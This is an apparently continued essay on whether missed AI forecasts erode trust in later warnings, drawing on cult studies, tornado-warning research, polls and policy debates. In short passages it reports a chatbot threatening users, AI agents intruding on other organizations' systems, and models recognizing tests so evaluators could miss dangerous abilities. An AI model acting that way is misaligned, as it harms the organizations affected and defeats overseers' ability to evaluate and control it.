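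The cult comparison often relies on the belief that failed prophecies make people more committed. That belief comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted that a flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, Martin announced that the group's goodness had prevented the flood, and her followers sought converts more eagerly than before.

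*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly opened papers to argue that this account is false. The group had been looking for converts before the date, and it broke up soon afterwards. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and pressed her to write the message that explained the failure. In the 1956 book, only 8 of the 33 people at the group's Michigan meetings were strongly committed, which conflicts with Festinger's statement a year later that 25 to 30 members "believed completely".

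Later studies of other groups mostly failed to find the effect. Thomas Kelly argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023) that scholars who think religious groups usually survive failed prophecies have studied too many survivors, because groups that collapsed are harder to find. One influential review cited five cases of survival. According to Kelly, two groups fell apart immediately, one lost many members, and nobody can confirm what happened to another.

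Critics of AI warnings therefore can't assume that a missed date will make believers more fervent. But Kelly counts only belief in the flood. The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, objects that Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general even after the flood didn't come. Martin gave up the date but kept the outlook behind it, which is what critics accuse AI forecasters of doing. Whether that is unreasonable depends on how much the failed date should have counted against the outlook, and the case of one UFO group can't show how much a failed AI forecast should count.

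Both sides had relied on *When Prophecy Fails*. The LessWrong discussion *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* points out that Yudkowsky used the book as a source for an essay on how groups become more extreme.

Calling a group a cult is legitimate when the evidence is about its conduct, such as isolating members or demanding obedience. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* describes the Zizians as a "cult-like group" linked to six deaths. It says their leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it, but was not representative of the wider community concerned about AI. The group's crimes are not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

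The closest equivalent among people who warn about AI is the word "denial". Yampolskiy compares "AI risk denial" to climate change denial, and complains that sceptics call the warnings "crypto-religious" and "paranoid". He defines deniers as people who reject any concern about AI, but gives as an example a 2009 panel of AI researchers that had reviewed research on how to guide the behaviour of autonomous systems. The panel had expressed scepticism only about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. Nobody has measurements of superintelligence comparable to climate scientists' measurements of the warming that deniers reject, and Yampolskiy concedes that "skepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about future AI.

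### Jobs, AGI and extinction under one label

Thelot's essay describes the "AI doomer script" as a single story, in which "mass technological unemployment" is followed by an intelligence explosion and then by salvation or destruction. Many people believe only part of this. An economist can expect AI to take millions of jobs without fearing extinction, and someone who fears extinction may think it could come before AI affects employment much. Thelot also takes the promise of paradise mainly from enthusiasts and the threat of extinction from people who warn about AI, so few people hold the whole view.

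Treating these claims as a single claim makes the failure of one look like the failure of all. If radiologists keep their jobs, a reader may conclude that the "doomers" were wrong, although the forecast about radiologists had nothing to do with extinction.

The podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied drew more pessimistic than optimistic conclusions about extinction and similar risks (106 to 87), but more optimistic than pessimistic ones about jobs (66 to 36). When the researchers paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments from different speakers, 82% of the pairs on existential risk contradicted each other, compared with 37% on jobs. For example, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the losses would correct themselves. About three-quarters of all the conclusions relied on at least one unstated assumption, so listeners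 could easily miss the step from one claim to another.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus separates the timing of AGI from the need to prepare. He writes that forecasts of AGI within two or three years "don't even pass the sniff test", but he agrees with the people who make them about preparing for the future. He thinks even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot" of time.

Combining the claims is reasonable when one depends on another. If someone fears both unemployment and extinction because they believe AI will soon outperform people at nearly everything, strong evidence against that belief should weaken both fears.

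Yampolskiy merges different claims in the other direction. He defines "AI Risk" to include both present harms, such as discrimination, and the possible extinction of humanity, then writes that AI safety researchers and others broadly agree on the need to address it. His evidence includes an open letter about autonomous weapons, but people could sign that letter without agreeing that superintelligence might kill everyone.

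### Motives

David Sacks and Yampolskiy both appeal to their opponents' financial motives, though each could be right about those motives and still be wrong about AI. Sacks uses the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg reports. Yampolskiy argues against AI developers by quoting the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that a man finds it hard to understand something "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it".

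An appeal to motive is most useful when people can't check a claim themselves and have to decide whom to trust. It works best with evidence of what the motive led someone to do, which is much better than evidence that they stood to gain. Thomas reports that some suppliers refused to certify equipment as safe for the year 2000 even though they knew it had never contained a clock, which pushed customers into buying replacements.

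Y2K also shows that a costly overreaction can happen without anyone lying for profit. Quiggin found that consultants amplified the fear but didn't create it, and he put more weight on the incentives of ordinary managers. A manager who overspent on repairs risked little, because the absence of failures would look like success, but one who waited would take the blame for any breakdown.

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, examined how companies might use doubt about superintelligence as a political tool. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicized scepticism, which has another aim, such as preventing regulation. His main precedent was the tobacco industry's campaign of doubt, and he thought AI companies might run a similar one if regulation threatened their profits. He also thought academics might play down superintelligence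 to protect their field's reputation, since the field had lost funding before because of exaggerated promises.

Baum gave four reasons why such a campaign could be unusually effective:

- The experts best able to judge the danger would often be the people building the technology.
- Many computer scientists already doubted that superintelligence was possible, and companies could use their honest doubts.
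- Nobody could settle the question by experiment before superintelligence existed.
- Some of the companies also ran the search engines and social networks where people get their information.

He found only hints of politicized scepticism at the time. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and only two of the 45 AGI projects in an earlier survey dismissed concern about the risks. He did not try to judge whether the sceptics were right, and he acknowledged that politicized scepticism could do good by preventing a harmful regulation.

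Events since then have partly supported Baum. Investors and company executives now fund campaigns against state AI laws, though those campaigns mostly talk about jobs and China. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned of catastrophe more often than they have denied it. Baum had also suggested that companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation. But a theory that explains both denial and concern as self-interest can't show whether a particular executive is sincere. Judging that would require seeing what companies do when a safety rule would cost them money, or internal documents like those that exposed the tobacco companies.

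## Whether false alarms cost later warnings their credibility

Researchers who have studied whether a failed forecast makes the public less willing to listen to later warnings disagree about the answer, but people on all sides of the AI debate take it for granted that it does. Sceptics think the public would be right to stop listening, while people who fear AI worry that the public will then ignore a real danger.

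How much credibility each false alarm takes away matters a great deal. Katja Grace's shepherd, for whom stopping one wolf attack was worth 99 false alarms, needs villagers who will still come at the hundredth call. Suppose they are certain to come at first. If each false alarm makes them 2% less likely to come, the chance falls to about 14% by the hundredth call. If each makes them 0.1% less likely, it is still 91%.

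### Shocks and unreliable alarms

The usual source for the belief that false alarms make people complacent is *Cry Wolf*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. In his experiments, people waited for an electric shock, learned that the experimenters had cancelled it, and then faced the same threat again. Measurements such as heart rate suggested that they were less afraid the second time.

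However, fear is an imperfect measure of belief. In *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half of them also did another stressful task, which ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. Their heart rates then suggested that they were less afraid than the others, although the shock was just as certain. People who react less to a second threat may likewise be calmer without doubting it. Breznitz's method also gave people no way to protect themselves from the shock, so it could not show whether they would have ignored advice to do so.

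Bliss (1993) studied how people respond to alarms in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*. His later experiments, summarized in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found that people respond in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. If so, false alarms make people respond less often but don't make them stop responding, which is also how a reasonable person would behave.

### Why studies of tornado warnings disagree

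Tornado warnings allow a more realistic test, because people can take shelter and the US National Weather Service records its warnings. About three in four are false alarms, meaning no tornado touched down in the warned area while the warning was in effect.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false, even after they controlled for differences such as storm strength. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a fairly typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. They also concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing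 more tornadoes, because the gains and losses would roughly cancel out.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done, whereas Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Between 2008 and 2010, they interviewed 804 people in 17 counties by phone, within about a month of a tornado or a warning there. Their results imply that when a county's share of false alarms was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

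That is a large effect, but the share of false alarms varied only between the 17 counties, so some other difference between them might explain it. It is also unclear from the interviews how the effect would work. Almost two-thirds of people rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, where 1 meant never, although more than half the warnings in most areas were false. People's impressions of how often false alarms happened also did not predict whether they acted.

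Lim and colleagues found no such effect in a 2016 online survey of about 4,000 adults in the southeastern United States. The share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person had acted on a warning. A small sample probably doesn't explain this result, because the estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one in the phone interviews, at least among the people surveyed. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take more precautions.

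Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. In the counties that Lim and colleagues covered, an average of 87 to 88% of warnings were false, and a few more may make little difference to people already used to so many. They also allowed for differences between states, which removes some regional differences that might have affected the earlier results. Their respondents had to remember what they did, possibly long before, while Trainor and colleagues asked within weeks. The casualty study and the later surveys could also both be right, because tornadoes kill few of the people who receive a warning. A small increase in the number who ignore one could therefore raise deaths considerably without showing up in a survey.

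Forecasters often believe that false alarms make people less likely to trust later warnings. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, James Spann, a television meteorologist in Birmingham, Alabama, says he has "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in 2011. Almost 80% of the warnings there had been false. But Alabama is one of the states where Lim and colleagues found no such effect five years later.

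Forecasters can also lose trust by failing to warn. Lim and colleagues report that *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both tornadoes without a warning and false alarms reduced trust in the Weather Service. If the same is true of AI, the panels and sceptics who did not expect its recent progress in mathematics could also lose some credibility.

Tornadoes are an imperfect guide to AI because everyone knows that they exist, so a false alarm raises doubts only about the forecast. A false alarm about AI could also make people doubt the danger, since nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. A closer parallel is an earthquake prediction by Iben Browning, a business consultant. He gave a 50% chance of a major earthquake near New Madrid, Missouri, around 3 December 1990. Schools closed, but no earthquake came. Trainor and colleagues list Erwin Atwood and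 Ann Marie Major's study of the episode among those that found little effect on later warnings. This parallel is also imperfect, because people in Missouri knew that earthquakes were real.

### Does giving the odds protect a forecaster?

In an experiment that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published in 2015, people repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer aid advised them when to use salt, sometimes unnecessarily. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. But a slightly lower rate did not significantly change how often people followed the advice, so Lim and colleagues count the study as evidence against a false-alarm effect. Adding a probability to the forecast helped more, leading people to follow the advice more often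 and make better decisions.

The psychologist Sarah Jenkins and her colleagues had participants read an expert's forecast about a natural hazard, then told them that an outcome the expert had thought unlikely had happened. The expert lost less credibility after giving a numerical probability, such as 20%, than after only calling the outcome "unlikely".

Both experiments suggest that forecasters should give numbers. But the participants saw those numbers, while most people hear about an AI forecast from a headline or a critic. AI 2027's title probably reached many people who never saw its median estimates. Stating the odds probably protects a forecaster's credibility with people who read the forecast, but much less with those who hear about it second-hand.

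### Experiments with warnings about AI

No published experiment seems to have measured how people respond to a new warning after learning that an earlier AI forecast did not come true by its predicted date. The closest experiments used forecasts whose dates were still in the future.

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups (*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people more worried about unemployment caused by technology, but not more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Earlier dates generally had no more effect than later ones.

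*People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary from Menon's university, UC Merced, reports that only the 2060 date significantly increased people's worry about losing jobs, and that the researchers thought that date might have seemed more credible. If so, a very early date can make a warning less credible even before the forecast has failed. That explanation is a guess, because the experiment didn't test how credible people found the forecasts. The same summary states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the published abstract.

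The 2026 group could provide the missing evidence. Its members read a forecast whose date is about to pass. In 2027, researchers could ask them how they regard a new forecast and compare their answers with those of the group that read no forecast.

Messages about extinction still affect people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five news items about catastrophic risks from AI, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about catastrophic risks raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This was a year after the pause letter, so earlier warnings had not stopped people from responding to new ones. However,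 the effect was modest, and the researchers measured it immediately afterwards.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics such as the AI Now Institute claim. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect did not recur in the next experiment, which was larger. People in every group thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. This is good evidence about what readers worry about, but the critics also fear that politicians are distracted, and the experiments did not include politicians.

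Extinction can be a poor theme for a campaign even if people don't remember any false alarms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. They suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their experience. The test did not show which explanation was right, and most of the researchers work for groups that campaign or advise on such issues. But if any of the explanations is right, a sceptic cannot assume that a weak response to talk of extinction comes from disappointment with earlier forecasts.

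Warnings can be very persuasive to people who choose to listen. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The event took place in March 2026, seven months after David Sacks declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. But people who go to such a talk are unusually interested, there was no comparison group, and Soares had an obvious interest in the result.

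### Public opinion after the claims of refutation

Americans were still worried about AI more than a year after Sacks's post. In the poll behind AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Trippenbach and colleagues report that before GPT-5 came out, about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI.

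These figures make it unlikely that the missed dates and the disappointment over GPT-5 caused a collapse in concern. The polls asked different questions of different people, so they don't establish that concern rose. They also can't show what people would have thought if no forecast had failed. Suppose the misses lowered the share of worried people by 5 percentage points and other events raised it by 10. Polls would show a rise of 5 points, and the misses would seem not to have reduced concern.

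Any of several other events could have hidden a loss of trust in forecasters. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and data centres became an issue in the midterm elections. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the government, and news of Jacob Coxon's resignation reached millions of people.

Concern about AI is also different from belief in a particular warning. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Someone can fear such trucks without having heard a forecast of AGI, or while thinking the forecasters are foolish.

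Surveying the same people repeatedly can show which of them changed their minds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), for example, covers a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in the previous round in February and March. But people who hear about missed dates probably follow AI news, so they hear about AI's successes too. An experiment would separate the effects of the two by reminding a random half of its participants of a missed date, such as Elon Musk's for the end of 2025, before showing everyone the same new warning.

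### Legislators and researchers

Much less is known about legislators than about the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports 2022 and 2023 surveys of local officials and notes that few studies cover political elites. Both surveys came before the disputes over GPT-5 and AI 2027, so they can't show how officials reacted to either.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal and mixed. White House advisers cited GPT-5's reception to argue against warnings about AGI, but politicians may cite a failed forecast to justify a decision they have already made. The council that commissioned James Lighthill's report may have done the same. The administration still intervened over Mythos, so any trust the forecasters had lost did not stop officials from acting on a danger they could see.

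Researchers have answered more surveys, though none seems to have covered whether failed forecasts changed their opinion of a warning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on which three kinds of AI risk most concerned them for the years to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, had only 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities had 21.6%. The results show that experts' concerns vary widely, but not whether failed forecasts influenced them.

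The AI researchers in Grace's surveys expected human-level AI sooner in 2023 than in 2022, so they still took the possibility seriously after six decades of missed dates. Specialists do sometimes hold a missed forecast against the person who made it. Zvi Mowshowitz lost some trust in Anthropic over Dario Amodei's forecast about code, but he did not become less worried about AI. If the public makes the same distinction, a missed date may damage the forecaster's reputation more than it damages the warning. No one has yet tested whether the public does so.

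## What weight forecasts should carry in policy

Even after some forecasts have failed, legislators have to decide how far to rely on those whose dates have not yet passed. Some researchers would keep probabilities of extinction out of policy. Others want governments to act early because waiting for proof could be disastrous, while opponents of new rules think that acting early is the worse mistake. Much of this disagreement concerns the most drastic policies, and many milder ones would be worth having whichever forecast is right.

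### The case against extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a probability estimate it cannot explain. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify such an estimate and reject all of them.

One way to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction is to use a reference class of past events. People have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

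Another way is to calculate the risk from a reliable model. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

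Track records can't easily show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. This flaw hardly ever matters on an ordinary mix of questions. Identifying the better forecaster would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

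Those huge numbers depend on the mix of questions. If all the questions were about rare events, exaggeration would show much sooner. If someone gave each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none happened, that would be fairly strong evidence of exaggeration, because there is only about a 5% chance of that result when the estimates are right. But someone would still have to show that skill with other rare events carries over to AI.

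Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that those who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That political principle is defensible, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk.

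Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of benchmark scores or economic effects, because people can check them, but the wording of the question often makes them less useful. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought policymakers could learn very little from that.

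A product manager at Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities makes forecasters accountable and works well alongside other tools, such as scenario planning. This is a good defence of publishing numerical forecasts of AI progress, but it is weaker for forecasts of extinction, because nobody can score those in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the original essay objected that they can't know this if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and asked them to check that the policies also help if it is high.

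### Measures that help in many futures

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They recommend *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Most of the measures they list should help even if their prediction is wrong. These include research on risks, technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, incident reporting, and legal protection for whistleblowers.

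Some people who reject their outlook accept much of this advice. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls their view of AI "deeply wrong" but says their policy conclusions may be correct.

They also favour some measures that would backfire if their view is wrong. Encouraging companies to release open models would stop a few firms from controlling AI, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They advise governments to go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if superintelligence is fairly unlikely in the near future, so they too rely on a forecast, though they have not tried to put a number on it.

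Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) were careful not to exploit a failed forecast that seemed to favour them. In August 2025, David Sacks used the state of the industry to declare the "Doomer narratives" wrong. The next month, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that anyone drawn to their thesis by disappointment with GPT-5 had possibly misunderstood it. Their argument is about how slowly people adopt technology, and one model's reception provides little evidence about that.

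### Waiting as a bet

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments that want better evidence before they act. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no particular policy. They thought AI progress up to 2030 might slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically.

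In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a lack of evidence is sometimes a reason to regulate. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what companies may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how companies go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. A lack of evidence may justify postponing a ban, but it is also a reason to require labels, because they supply the missing information.

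Casper and his co-authors propose 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court.

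They also warn against trusting a good safety record. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. This is a useful reply to people who point out that AI companies keep releasing models without causing a catastrophe. But the engineers also had specific safety warnings, so the case is better evidence that ignoring other evidence is dangerous than that a safety record is useless.

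Their historical argument is less convincing. They quote similar-sounding calls for more evidence from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a critic of climate policy in 1990 and members of Congress opposing a California AI bill in 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which. Industries have used such calls to delay regulation. But people also ask for evidence about dangers that turn out to be imaginary, so the wording can't show whether the danger from AI is real.

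Casper and colleagues also criticised an article in which 17 researchers, including Narayanan, argued that "highly committal" AI policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They complained that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to companies. In July 2025 the 17 and three others, this time listing such ties, recommended testing before release, more public disclosure and legal protection for independent researchers. Both groups therefore want governments to help produce evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of what AI researchers from many countries agree on, likewise favours more transparency and reporting from leading developers. The two groups still disagree about how much evidence should come before a restriction.

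### What early rules cost

Opponents of new rules reply that mistakes in regulation are harder to see than accidents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review drafted mostly by AI models, sets out this case well. It argues that large companies can afford compliance costs that would ruin a start-up, that barriers to open models concentrate power in a few laboratories, and that nobody can count the inventions people never attempted. The review adds that people can use fear of an extreme disaster to justify almost any precaution.

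People can also fear AI without trusting governments to control it. *AI regulation is unsafe* argues that officials tend to protect small, well-organized groups at everyone else's expense. The R Street Institute (2023), Adam Thierer's think tank, pointed out that professional bodies had already developed ethical norms for the use of algorithms. These norms are flexible, but a company under competitive pressure can ignore them.

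Early laws can also lock in categories that soon stop making sense. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that treats all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk. It would place the same burden on a system that decides claims as on one that only converts scanned forms into text.

Some bad rules are easier to undo than others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. These restrictions did harm, but court rulings and executive action eventually reversed most of them, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But regulating too little can be a permanent mistake, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

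Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for measures that restrict people before any harm occurs, burden companies for what criminals might do, or bypass the normal legislative process. They doubt that limiting access to powerful models gains more than a few months, because rivals catch up quickly, but they accept that a few months can help defenders prepare. Helping defenders prepare was the purpose of Anthropic's limited preview of Mythos.

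*Radical Optionality* argues for keeping governments' options open. It agrees that governments have often regulated new technologies badly, but warns that delay "carries its own risks".

### The cost-loss rule

Katja Grace's shepherd had to choose between a cheap precaution and a possible loss, and weather forecasters have a general rule for that choice. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of the bad weather is above 10%.

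The reason is that doing nothing costs, on average, the probability of the event multiplied by the loss. The precaution costs the same whatever happens. It is therefore worth taking when

probability > cost of the precaution ÷ loss avoided

Suppose an AI safety rule costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units. The ratio is the same as the shepherd's, so the rule is worth having if the risk is above 1%. In the earlier example, a missed date lowered the risk of disaster from 5% to 3.75%, so the rule would still be worth having. If the risk had started at 1.2%, the same proportional fall would have lowered it to 0.9%, and the rule would no longer be worth its cost.

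The threshold also depends on how well the rule works:

| Share of the loss the rule prevents | Threshold | Risk falls from 5% to 3.75% | Risk falls from 1.2% to 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1% | Still worth having | No longer worth having |
| A quarter | 4% | No longer worth having | Never worth having |

A failed forecast should change a policy only if it moves the estimated risk across the threshold at which the policy is justified. Someone who uses the failed forecast to argue against an effective rule with little burden has to show that the estimated risk is now very small, which is much harder than showing that it has fallen.

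The rule works poorly for AI catastrophe, though, because its 1% threshold lies between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the experts' 3%. The experts would take the precaution and the superforecasters would reject it, and the rule provides no way to decide which group to trust.

Deciding whether to take a precaution also requires an estimate of the probability of disaster without it, and people who estimate the risk from AI rarely say what they assume about future safeguards. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated the difficulty with the example of an asteroid. If people were certain to divert it, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. A world without precautions is harder to imagine with AI, because companies make their products more controllable to sell them.

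Some people count extinction as an infinite loss because it would prevent the lives of everyone who might be born later. Any chance of extinction, however small, would then justify accepting any finite loss to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The reasoning also defeats itself, because a safety rule with a tiny chance of causing extinction would carry an infinite expected loss too.

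Weather forecasters can test their rule over hundreds of nights to see whether it saves money, but a government can't test it that way for extinction. The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, so it doesn't account for the complaint of someone who loses access to a useful open model because of a danger they don't believe in.

Finally, the simple rule leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the risk is 3%, and a year of research would show for certain whether the danger is real. Acting now costs 1, and a disaster costs 100. Waiting, and acting only if the danger proves real, costs 0.03 on average if no disaster strikes during the year. But if 1 of the 3 percentage points is the chance of disaster before the research is finished, waiting costs 1% × 100 + 2% × 1 = 1.02, slightly more than acting now. Timelines are most useful in this calculation, because the chance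 of harm during the wait depends on how soon dangerous AI could arrive.

### Which policies depend on dates

The RAND review recommends sorting policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Current American proposals fall into three rough groups when sorted this way.

| Policy | Example | Dependence on dates |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Low |
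| Rules triggered by measured capability | Power to block models that fail safety tests | Moderate |
| Pauses and bans | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | High |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that companies with annual revenue above $500 million will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and that the penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million.

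Incident-reporting laws would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2060, because incidents have already begun. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all intruded on other organizations' systems. The wording of the laws matters more than any timeline. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that American state laws may be poorly suited to events like OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, and that the European reporting duty also has important gaps.

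Sceptics can also support rules triggered by measured capability, since these restrict nobody until a model has the dangerous ability. The RAND review suggests two signs that AGI may be closer than governments have assumed. One is AI completing software projects that take several weeks without help, and the other is AI automating more than half of AI research. By November 2026, public models had reached 27 hours on METR's measure, about two-thirds of a working week.

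Three federal proposals would create a regulator able to block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), they differ in how far they go:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
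- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Triggers work only if someone can measure the ability in time. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so testers could miss a dangerous ability until after release. A regulator also has to exist before the trigger is reached. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would not apply until July 2028. The RAND review calls the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That is reasonable advice for an agency hiring experts, but those three years could determine whether this bill takes effect in time.

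If dangerous AI is decades away, a pause now would delay medical and other benefits, and safety researchers would have only weak systems to study. If it is a year away, a pause may be one of the few measures that could work quickly enough. A forecast that missed its date therefore matters much more in a debate about pauses and bans than in one about incident reports.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has not become law. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The ban on superintelligence alone would impose little burden if nobody could build it for decades, but the other measures would impose a large burden immediately. *Reason* magazine complained that the bill would criminalize today's AI.

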